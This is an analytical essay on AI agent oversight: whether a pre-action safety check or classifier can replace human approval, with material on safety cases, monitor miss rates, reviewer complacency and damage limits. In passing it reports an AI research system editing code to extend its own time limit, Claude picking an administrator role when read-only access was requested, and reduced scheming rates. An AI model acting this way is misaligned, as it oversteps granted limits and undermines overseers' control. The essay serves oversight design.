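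A check's result is more likely to be able to replace a review when the check has a narrow use. Suppose the company lets the check approve a deletion only if the agent created the volume in the same session and the cloud provider's records show that no other program has ever attached to it. The company keeps the model version fixed, tests the check on many such volumes, and sends everything else to an engineer. It can then state the domain of use, collect relevant validation data, and detect when a proposed deletion falls outside that domain.

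But a use this narrow may not need a language model. A short conventional program could compare the creation records and attachment history, give the same answer every time, and be much easier to qualify. A language model would be more useful for evidence that is hard to reduce to fixed rules, such as an old message that mentions a monthly billing run. Those are also the cases where the company would find it hardest to define the domain and show that the model rarely misses anything.

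The company can still use the simulator without qualifying it. In aviation, a tool needs to be qualified only if someone uses it to show that they have met a requirement. The simulator could check every deletion for harm and stop the agent if it found any, while deletions that passed would still get the usual review. It would then have to be good enough to justify its cost and false alarms, but it wouldn't have to be reliable enough to replace the engineer.

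## How does a safety case weigh a passed check?

The storage company can offer a pass as evidence even if it never qualifies its simulator. If a customer asked it to show that deleting the volume was acceptable, the company would probably point to the pass record. In a safety case, it would also have to write down each step between that record and its conclusion, including any that seem too obvious to mention.

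The record directly supports only one claim, that the check ran and returned a pass. To conclude from this that the deletion is acceptably safe, the company needs at least five more claims, and the missing billing job makes one of them false.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "no service needs this volume". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a log or a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Large claims usually depend on smaller ones, so a safety case looks like a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

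According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and many other industries have since adopted them. Engineers often draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where each item of evidence refers to data or results and is not itself a claim. The pass record would go at the bottom of the tree. The company couldn't connect it directly to the claim "the deletion is acceptably safe" without an argument in between.

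Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases for this gap. The template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

"Acceptably safe" is also a weaker claim than "harmless". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers of the most capable AI models could use the method, uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk". Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept. British regulators use a principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the owner of a risk to keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A ten-minute search for other users of the volume would hardly be disproportionate if it could prevent a failed billing run.

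### A small case for one deletion

A real safety case would cover all the deletions the agent might make, but a single deletion is easier to follow. In this example, the main claim is "deleting this volume today is acceptably safe", and the evidence is the log line "simulated, no harm predicted".

In Assurance 2.0, their method for building safety cases, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby separate a claim about a measurement from the useful claim that people want to draw from it. Here, the measured claim is that the simulator returned a pass, and the useful claim is that no service will lose data it needs. Even the measured claim assumes that the log is accurate and that the entry refers to the right volume.

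To connect a passed check to a claim of safety, the company needs side claims, which are conditions that must hold for the inference to work. Each side claim can have defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt it. A defeater is "sustained" if it turns out to be correct.

| Side claim | A defeater | Status in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated state matches the real one | The inventory omits a service that uses the volume | Sustained, because it omits the billing job |
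| The list of harms is complete | The deletion could destroy records that the company must keep by law, without disrupting any service | Open, because nobody has checked |
| The horizon is long enough | A service may need the volume only after the simulated period ends | Open, because the record gives no horizon |
| The miss rate has a known and tolerable upper bound | The company may have tested the simulator only on deletions that harm listed services | Open, because the engineer has seen no test results |
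| The reviewer judged independently | The engineer may have read the pass and looked at nothing else | Open, because the log doesn't show what they examined |

The simulator missed the billing failure because the inventory didn't include the billing job. The harm comes weeks after the deletion, but even a simulation covering a year would have passed the deletion without that job. The horizon would have been the problem if the inventory had included the job and the simulation had covered only one week.

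The list of harms isn't the problem either. The simulator covers services that lose their data, but it had no record of this one. A single miss can't refute an upper bound on the miss rate, since even a check that misses only 1% of harmful deletions will miss some. But the billing job does give the company a reason to ask whether its tests included any deletions of this kind. A reviewing engineer could have ignored the pass, searched the inventory with great care and still missed the job.

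The company can see what to repair because it knows which side claim failed. Simulating further ahead or checking for more harms would have made the simulator more impressive, but it would not have changed the result for this volume. The same defeater now applies to every earlier pass that relied on the same inventory.

The company could strengthen the case with a separate argument that doesn't depend on the inventory. If it had a tested backup on different storage, it could argue that the deletion is acceptable even if some service needs the volume, because engineers could restore the data in an hour. This argument has its own defeaters, though. At PocketOS, the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. If the company keeps backups for only two weeks, the copy could also be gone by the time the billing job fails.

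### Who looks for the defeaters, and in what order?

The people who built the simulator can list the weaknesses they know about, but they didn't know about the inventory gap. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend that a safety case also have challengers from outside the developer whose explicit goal is to find flaws in its reasoning. At the storage company, someone from the finance team would be a good challenger because they would probably ask about billing, even if they knew nothing about simulators.

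A long list of doubts needs an order. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by four things:

- how much the defeater would reduce confidence in the main claim
- whether it would break the logic of the argument
- how likely it is to be sustained
- how much work it would take to resolve

The doubt about the inventory would rank near the top on all four. If the inventory is incomplete, the inference from "no listed service is harmed" to "no service is harmed" fails. Inventories are often out of date, and someone could check this volume's attachment history in a few minutes. A dispute about whether the simulator's true miss rate is 2% or 3% could take weeks to settle and might not change the decision.

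### Keeping safety and confidence apart

People who write safety cases have to explain why the system is safe and why readers should believe that explanation. Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, thought mixing the two made safety cases long and hard to follow. They proposed a safety argument that covers only hazards and their control, and a separate confidence argument that covers doubts about the safety argument.

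The confidence argument connects to the safety argument at marked points. Each point can be an item of evidence, a piece of context that the safety argument takes for granted, or an inference from one claim to another. At each point, the confidence argument identifies gaps in knowledge, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits, and explains why the remaining gaps are tolerable.

For the storage volume, the mark on the pass record would lead to evidence about whether the simulator works and suits this task. The mark on the context would lead to the question of whether the inventory is complete, and the mark on the final inference to whether "no service loses data" is enough to make a deletion acceptable.

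This is tidy, and it makes it harder to mention the inventory without defending it, but a busy manager may read the short safety argument and never open the other document. At NASA, the warning that the foam was far outside Crater's test data appeared on an engineer's slide but not in a manager's summary, and a separate document of doubts would be even easier to overlook.

### Soundness, weight of evidence and residual doubts

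Assurance 2.0 keeps these doubts closer to the main argument. It requires people to judge a case in several ways, and a good result in one doesn't make up for a bad result in another.

A safety case first needs a sound argument, which means that the conclusion must follow if all the premises are true, and people must have good reason to believe the premises. In "No listed service uses the volume, so no service uses it", the conclusion does not follow as written. Adding the premise "the inventory lists every service" fixes the logic, but someone then has to support that premise. The main practical benefit of this rule is that it makes unstated assumptions explicit, so readers can dispute them.

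They then weigh the evidence by asking how well it separates the claim from its opposite. One common measure is:

Weight = log [P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)]

Evidence that is equally likely either way has a weight of zero and supports neither conclusion. If the simulator had the error rates that Anthropic first reported for auto mode, the ratio for a pass would be about six, which is useful but not overwhelming evidence. But the simulator passes practically all deletions that harm only an unlisted service, so for those the ratio is about 1 and the weight is about zero. How much a logged pass supports safety therefore depends on the harm being considered.

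The volume's attachment history could carry much more weight. A full year of records would almost certainly show any monthly job that used the volume, so a blank history would be strong evidence that no such job existed.

Some doubts will remain after this work, and someone has to decide whether to accept them. Safety engineers call this person the risk owner. Feakins and colleagues give an example from AI, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported reducing scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. The developer may choose to accept the remaining risk. At the storage company, the engineer who clicked "approve" in effect accepted the doubt about the inventory, but probably did not know it existed, so this hardly seems to count as accepting a residual risk.

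### Confidence in a claim about probability

A safety case can include two kinds of numbers that people easily confuse. One is a probability in the claim itself, such as "at most one in 200 of the agent's deletions will harm a service". The other is how confident people are that the argument for this claim is right.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny, and 95% of past forecasts of sun have been right. The 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is, which is separate from the prediction about the weather. A judgment of how safe a system is should likewise depend on both kinds of information.

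A developer can make a bold claim that is hard to support, such as "This deletion will harm nothing," or a modest one that is easier to support, such as "If this deletion harms something, engineers can repair it within a day." With a tested backup, the company could be much more confident in the modest claim, which would be enough for many purposes.

According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who wants to establish a probability about the system to state it inside the argument and justify it there. For a pre-action check, the miss rate should therefore be a separate claim, supported by seeded tests or audits. An engineer's general feeling of being "95% sure" about the simulator would not be a substitute.

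For cars and aircraft, standards such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C set how much rigour each level of risk requires. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no such standard, so its developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

### What 95% confidence requires

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The case argued that an AI system lacked the ability to help attackers, and the fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. They used two methods from Assurance 2.0. If *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities that each component holds, then:

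- Product: overall confidence = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*
- Sum of doubts: overall confidence = 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *pₙ*)]

With either method, reaching 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. The seventh root of 0.95 is about 0.993, and dividing a total doubt of 5% equally among seven components leaves about 0.7% for each. With only 95% confidence in each component, the product would be about 70%.

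Few people could honestly claim to be 99.3% sure that an inventory is complete or that nobody has overlooked a type of harm. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. A full safety case also has far more than seven components.

The same arithmetic applies to the storage volume. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the billing run failed a careful outsider had put the completeness of the inventory at 80% and each of the other four side claims at 95%. The product is about 65%. Raising all four of the others to 99% would bring it to 77%. Raising only the inventory to 95% would do about the same, probably with much less work. No improvement elsewhere could take the total above 80%, because the case can't be more certain than any claim it depends on.

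Multiplying the confidence in each claim gives the exact confidence in all of them only if the claims are independent. Adding up the doubts doesn't need this assumption, because it covers the worst case, in which the claims never fail together. With five claims at 95% each, adding the doubts leaves 75% confidence, and multiplying gives 77%. If all five would fail for the same reason, such as a bad inventory, the right answer would be 95%.

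A safety case that requires several claims to hold fails if any one of them fails, so for a given level of doubt in each claim, it is better for the claims to fail together. The opposite is true of the check and the human reviewer, because harm gets through only when both fail.

Shared causes are also a problem when a case has alternative lines of argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for one claim might make high confidence easier to reach. If the storage company had 65% confidence in its argument from the simulator and 90% in its argument from backups, and the two were independent, the chance that both fail would be 3.5%. If the company had used the inventory to choose which volumes to back up, the arguments would not be independent, and the chance could be as high as 10%.

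### Where would the numbers come from?

These calculations need an estimate for every claim at the bottom of the tree. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method with language models in place of the experts. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise their estimates. With language models, anyone could repeat the exercise and read the reasoning, which is rarely possible with a private meeting of specialists.

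That would improve transparency, but repeated estimates could all be wrong in the same way, because copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. If the storage simulator is itself a language model, using a similar model to estimate how often the simulator misses things would be especially unwise.

A more basic objection is that the calculations themselves may be unreliable. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined a dozen published methods. Developers had usually supported their method with an example that gave a reasonable-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and found that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that people should validate the methods before relying on them to decide whether a critical system is fit for use.

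Averaging or multiplying confidence across claims can give a misleading result. Suppose four of the five side claims are at 95% and there is no confidence at all in the inventory. The average is 76%, even though the argument fails. Multiplying avoids this mistake but can give a case a higher score because its author left claims out. A thorough author who divides a case into 500 claims, each 99.9% certain, gets a product of about 61%, while a careless author who writes down only five claims, each 99% certain, gets about 95%.

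Assurance 2.0 partly answers this by calculating probabilities only for arguments that people have already judged to be sound. The averaging example would never reach the calculation, because nobody could call an argument sound when a necessary premise has no support. The careless author's argument should also be rejected, since the missing claims would leave gaps in its logic.

This reply depends on someone noticing the gaps. If nobody asks whether the inventory is complete, the argument may look sound and receive a high score. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence, but they think that trying leads to better safety cases. This seems about right for the storage volume. The 65% figure was not a measurement, but the calculation was useful because it showed that the inventory deserved attention first.

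The number may also be a poor way to inform a decision. Barrett and colleagues favour visual displays for executives, who may have little technical background. Unlike a single percentage, a diagram with the inventory claim marked in red would show a manager where to direct their questions.

### Nimrod and the criticism that safety cases are paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier.

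Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, was scathing about the Nimrod's safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that it had missed the fire risk, and he believed a competent one would have caught the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed.

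A company with records of thousands of passed checks could easily fall into the same habit. Its engineers would start by believing the agent is safe, then collect passes to support that belief.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made the more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have analysts look for ways the system could cause harm. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches.

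Haddon-Cave's own remedy was to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on risk. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. An influential paper on AI has since suggested reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues consider this a misreading, because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. The idea still seems useful here. An engineer told to argue that the deletion would harm somebody would have more reason to phone the finance team than one told to argue that it was safe, who would have a reason to stop once the check passed.

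Defenders answer that "paper safety", as they call it, results from doing safety cases badly. According to Feakins and colleagues, developers should first identify hazards and assess the risk of each. They should then eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the others, and decide whether to accept what is left. The safety case records and explains this work, from the start of development until the system is retired. The storage company instead started from the simulator's output and asked what that could prove. If it had started from the hazard "a service loses data it needs" and asked how that could happen, an unlisted service would have been one of the more obvious answers.

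This is a good account of what a safety case should be, but it only partly answers the critics. The Ministry of Defence also expected proper risk management for the Nimrod and got paperwork instead. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in GSN, but the method's popularity doesn't show that it prevents accidents. Leveson's request for evidence that safety cases work remains reasonable.

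### Do AI safety cases repeat the mistake?

AI developers took up safety cases quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues support the idea but argue that much of the work on frontier AI uses the name without enough of the method. Researchers who do that work justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in aviation and nuclear power. If the AI version leaves out the practices used in those industries, that record is little evidence of how well it will work.

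Their main complaint is that many proposed AI safety cases start only once a model is finished, then argue that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development. Tests, such as flying it without a crash, are only part of the case for its safety.

A pass record comes even later than a test of a finished model, since the check produces it just before the agent acts. The record can't show why the agent proposed the deletion, or whether the company should have allowed the agent to delete volumes at all. Those questions concern earlier decisions, and a safety case that consisted mostly of pass records would leave them unanswered.

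Some AI researchers are sceptical of safety cases altogether. Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer can produce one compelling case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers already collect evidence throughout a system's life and keep evaluating it after release. The criticism may still apply to safety cases as AI developers use them, even if it is wrong about their use in safety engineering.

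### What OpenAI asks of its monitors

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, move the safety case earlier, into training. They state that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. They call full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

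The documentation should cover live monitoring, among other safeguards. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI wants monitors with "high recall" for misaligned actions, and priority alerts that can automatically pause a run. High recall means a low false-negative rate, which is the right quantity to ask about. But the article reports no minimum recall and no required method for measuring it, and neither does *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a more detailed account by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. On these accounts, a developer has to aim for few misses but does not clearly have to state how many there are.

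卜 also reports that the high recall should apply to known types of misaligned behaviour. This is a sensible place to start, because testers can't easily measure how often a monitor misses something nobody has thought of. But it doesn't establish the side claim that the list of harms is complete. A monitor could catch every known type of misbehaviour and still miss a new one, and the lack of an alert would look the same as if the model had behaved well.

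Two other requirements would help people count misses. OpenAI wants developers to store transcripts of agents' activity in a form nobody can alter, which would let investigators revisit runs that raised no alert. It also wants them to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, that is an obvious defeater for a clean result.

Under the guidelines, as 卜 describes them, someone who didn't write the safety case also looks for holes in it, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is valid. There must also be a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

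This design is much better than a form with a "simulation result" field because someone is assigned to find defeaters and the consequences of finding one are decided in advance. A similar rule at the storage company would have suspended every deletion that relied on the inventory as soon as the billing run failed. But the dissenter, the leaders and the training team all work for OpenAI, whereas Barrett and colleagues wanted challengers from outside as well. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express, so they would not apply to a pre-action check on an agent that customers already use.

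OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), covers deployment. The company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It evaluates the safeguards as well as the model, and judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. It also uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one of them. Showing whether the layers tend to miss the same things would require separate evidence.

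The post gives particular weight to monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Measuring this is close to measuring a miss rate. OpenAI gives the example that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat than if it leaves it out. Reading the storage agent's reasoning might not have helped, though, because the agent had no bad intention to reveal and couldn't have mentioned a billing job it didn't know about.

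OpenAI has since proposed that rival developers adopt shared safety thresholds, starting with a check of monitorability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

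## What keeps a passed check from replacing review?

Even with a good safety case, the engineer may still see "no harm predicted" and click "approve". To prevent this, the storage company could change what the engineer sees, change what it asks them to do, limit the damage a wrong deletion can cause, or stop asking for approval. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on people who review agents, so much of the evidence again comes from studies of mammogram and airport X-ray screening.

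### Show warnings but no all-clear

The easiest remedy is to remove "no harm predicted" from the approval screen and keep it in the log for auditors. In Patterson and Kunar's mammogram experiments, people missed more of the cancers the aid had failed to flag when it marked those images clear than when it showed nothing.

Showing no message when a check passes only partly keeps people from treating the pass as a review. The software in Alberdi and colleagues' study never declared an image clear, yet readers who used it recalled far fewer of the cancers it left unmarked than readers without it. An engineer who knows that the simulator runs before every request will soon learn that no warning means a pass.

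The engineer also can't tell a silent pass from a simulator crash. It would be safer for the company to hold back any request for which the simulator didn't finish than to add a green tick showing that the check ran, because the tick would serve as another all-clear.

### Ask for the reviewer's judgement first

If the engineer must decide before seeing the simulator's result, a pass can't influence that first decision. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this order with 20 students. In each of two conditions, they judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. A simulated aid marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 images and left the other 20 cancers unmarked. In one condition, the marks appeared with the image. In the other, students answered, saw the aid's result, then answered again.

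Students missed 21% of the cancers when they answered first and 29% when the marks appeared immediately. False alarms did not differ significantly. However, the benefit depended on what the aid had done:

| Aid's output on a cancer image | Effect of answering first |
|---|---|
| Correct mark | More misses (11% instead of 6%) |
| Mark in the wrong place | Fewer misses |
| No mark | No significant difference |

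Unmarked cancers correspond to false passes, so the overall improvement is weak support for using this remedy against false passes. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit for unmarked cancers, though, because the statistical evidence for "no difference" was weak.

Students may not have improved on wrongly marked images by searching better. They took about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and only 0.5 seconds over the second. Kunar suggests that they took any mark as a sign that they had missed something. They only had to answer "present" or "absent", so they could get credit for a cancer they had never located. An engineer who sees a false pass gets no hint that something was missed.

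Making the aid optional worked less well in another of Kunar's experiments, where students could choose whether to see the marks after answering. They asked for the marks on 34% of images and were not significantly more likely to ask for them when there was a cancer. They raised fewer false alarms than when the marks appeared automatically (17% against 30%) but missed more cancers (32% against 26%).

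If the storage company asks the engineer first, its log will also contain a judgement that the pass had not influenced. From deletions that later proved harmful, the company could learn whether engineers and the simulator tend to miss the same things, and how often engineers drop an objection after a pass. It could also require someone to resolve every initial objection, even if the simulator later passes the deletion.

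Having engineers answer a question for every deletion adds a step, and they may rush through it because they expect the simulator to catch their mistakes. "Which services use this volume, and how do you know?" would be harder to answer mechanically than "Is this safe?", but some engineers would still end up pasting in the same sentence every time.

### Test reviewers with planted cases

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and then shows the screener whether they caught it. The storage company could similarly send engineers fake requests to delete a volume, each marked as having passed the automated check. Approving one would delete nothing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in agents' output to find out whether users still catch them.

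Planted cases measure how well people review, and may also help them review better by making harm seem less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each student saw 150 ordinary screens, 30 of which contained a target. When the researchers mixed in 50 more screens with known targets, the share of ordinary targets that students found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another. False alarms did not rise significantly.

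But when all the planted targets were of one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested a reason, which was that students looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often but did not inspect more of the screen. If something similar happens with agents, planting deletions that break listed services would not help an engineer notice an unlisted billing job.

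The planted screens also made up a quarter of everything the students saw. At that rate, an engineer who reviews 30 real deletions a week would also get ten fake ones. Most companies would probably plant far fewer, and these experiments don't show whether one a month would improve attention.

A concentrated drill might be more practical than planting screens throughout the task. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, a single block of practice screens, half of them with targets, worked about as well. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a study in which airport screeners also improved during a set of bags with many threats, and the improvement lasted into the next set, when threats were rare again.

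Some evidence also comes from working airports. Research cited by Becker and colleagues found higher detection rates at airports with threat image projection than at those without it, but the comparison can't separate the system's effect from other differences between the airports.

Planted cases can mislead if they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on 600 projected threats. In about one in six images, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw, the miss rate for projected threats at the airport that supplied the images would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

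That bias is small, but fake deletions could introduce a larger one. A careful engineer who looks up the volume and finds that it doesn't exist will know the request is a test. To test whether engineers investigate properly, the company would have to create a disposable volume with a believable history. Otherwise, engineers may learn to recognise the tests, and their good scores will be weak evidence of how they review real deletions.

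### Ask for fewer, larger decisions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its example, a reviewer who gets five requests a day reads them all, while one who gets five hundred is clicking automatically by the three-hundredth. The figures are illustrative, but some large AI companies share the concern. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued in response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. Perplexity and Anthropic both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

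People could make fewer decisions by approving a plan instead of every step. According to Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts. That difference is promising, but it doesn't measure how often users catch harm. A fair comparison would put the same harm in a plan and in a prompt, then count how often people stop it in each case.

The harm may also not appear in the plan. "Remove unused volumes to free disk space" is a sensible plan, but the agent may later wrongly decide that the billing volume is unused.

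Reducing the number of requests may not help much by itself. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, and participants in Yan's experiment did no better when a model removed some of the harmless requests. The reviewer probably also needs more time and information for each decision.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, recommends that users be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If an engineer rejects an agent's request to delete a storage volume, the agent might propose erasing the files on it instead, because it still has to free disk space. The engineer could rule out both with the instruction "Do not remove stored data during this task."

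The same study warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If the company turned fifty quick approvals into a standing permission, it could be basing its policy on the engineer's fatigue.

### State what the check did not cover

A fuller pass record for the storage volume might read: "The simulator predicted no harm to the 43 services in yesterday's inventory over the next 7 days. It did not check jobs missing from the inventory. In tests, it missed 6 of 40 harmful deletions." The numbers are invented, but an engineer who read this would understand much better what the pass meant.

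Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers use a stated time horizon or miss rate. The closest evidence is the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which volunteers approved fewer unsafe actions when the prompt gave them more facts. They answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with the shortest prompt, 77% with a full log and 82% with the same facts arranged around the consequence. But the two fuller displays took longer to review, and volunteers' ratings of their workload rose from 27 to about 44 on a 100-point scale.

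General warnings are less promising. Skitka's students knew their aid could fail but still missed many of the events it failed to announce. A warning such as "this simulation may be incomplete" would also look the same on every record, so engineers would soon stop reading it. A specific warning such as "Nobody has checked this volume's attachment history" is more useful because it gives them something to check.

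The record could also allow a third verdict besides "harm" and "no harm". Hossain and colleagues' software returns "unknown" when its evidence about earlier steps is incomplete. When it blocked both violations and unknowns, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

This works only if the software can detect that something is missing. The storage simulator could return "unknown" if it checked the cloud provider's records and found a program that was not in the inventory. If it checked only the inventory, it would still return a pass.

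An overlong record can be as useless as an incomplete one. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Few people would read that much before clicking "approve". Passi and Singh recommend showing the few cues that would let a person recognise a problem in time to act.

### Limit the damage whatever the verdict

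The company can also make wrong deletions easier to repair. The agent could detach the volume and leave it in a holding area for 35 days instead of deleting it immediately. When the billing job failed, an engineer would reattach the volume, and the billing run would be late but no data would be lost. This would work even if the simulator had missed the harm and the engineer had read nothing.

Let *q* be the share of passed deletions that are harmful, *w* the share of those harms that appear during the holding period, *c* the cost of repairing one in time, and *L* the cost of a permanent loss. Then:

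Expected cost per passed deletion = *q* × [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *L*]

Suppose one passed deletion in 110 is harmful, a permanent loss costs $100,000 and a repair costs $1,000. Without a holding period, the expected cost is about $900 per passed deletion. With a holding period in which 90% of the harms appear in time to be repaired, it falls to about $100. To get the same improvement from a better simulator, the company would have to cut the simulator's false-negative rate from 17% to about 2%.

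A volume in the holding area still takes up space that the engineer wanted to free, though moving it to cheaper storage would help. The holding period must also be long enough for the harm to appear. A job that runs once a year could still lose its data if the period ends before the next run. A holding period doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending customer records to a stranger.

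Staged release limits damage by exposing only part of a system at first, as CrowdStrike now does with its detection rules. The storage company could delete five of the 200 volumes and wait before continuing. But this works only if the harm appears before the next stage and the first few volumes resemble the rest.

Narrow permissions prevent some actions even when a check wrongly approves them. If the company gives the agent a credential that can't delete volumes, the agent can't use it to delete one, whatever the check decides. Anthropic also has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, that auto mode's classifier should never approve. Users who want such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. However, the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category.

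The agent must not be able to change these limits. Passi and Singh describe a test by the company Sakana AI of its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code. An agent that can grant permissions poses a similar risk. Anthropic reports that Claude, when asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the action.

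The arguments for these limits draw mainly on engineering reasoning and past accidents, not on controlled experiments with agents. The limits can also become formalities. A company may keep backups that nobody has tried to restore, or let an agent keep an administrator credential that was meant to be temporary. Engineers under pressure to free space may empty the holding area early, which makes deletions permanent without another review.

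### Should a person approve each action at all?

Anthropic does not think a person needs to review most actions in Claude Code. Auto mode stopped dangerous commands far more often than paid testers did. Frequent permission prompts can also lead people to remove their protection entirely. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for several types of subscriber.

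Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This brings in a person after repeated blocks, but it doesn't stop an action that the classifier wrongly allows from running.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with its main argument if people review a few important changes much better than they review routine prompts. That seems plausible, but the tester study didn't measure it. The user also has to identify the high-stakes changes in advance, for example with a rule that makes the agent ask before running any command that affects production. That rule would miss the storage volume if nobody had marked it as important.

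Passi and Singh argue that agents will always need human oversight, because they can go wrong both when turning a goal into a plan and when carrying out that plan. They think reliable agents may even be harder to oversee, since people become complacent. Their fieldwork also shows that local knowledge can help people catch an agent's errors. One scientist knew that a walking fly's left and right legs move alternately, so he plotted the position of both. If the two lines didn't alternate, he could tell at a glance that the agent's analysis had gone wrong somewhere.

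But they don't defend routine approval prompts, which they think can look like supervision even when the conditions for it are missing. They warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The engineer who approved the deletion could easily become one.

So both sides think habitual clicking is a poor safeguard. They differ over how much human involvement should replace it, and each position depends on facts that a company could check:

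| Position | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Let the classifier decide | It misses fewer of the company's harmful actions than reviewers do, reviewers would catch few of its misses, and the company can tolerate the remaining damage |
| Keep a person for their local knowledge | The person knows something relevant that the check lacks, has time to use it, and still looks after a pass |
| Keep a person for accountability | The person has enough authority and information to prevent the harm |

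The tester study supports letting the classifier decide only where reviewers, like the testers, don't own the project. A company could test its own project owners by planting harmful actions that the classifier passes and counting how many the owners stop.

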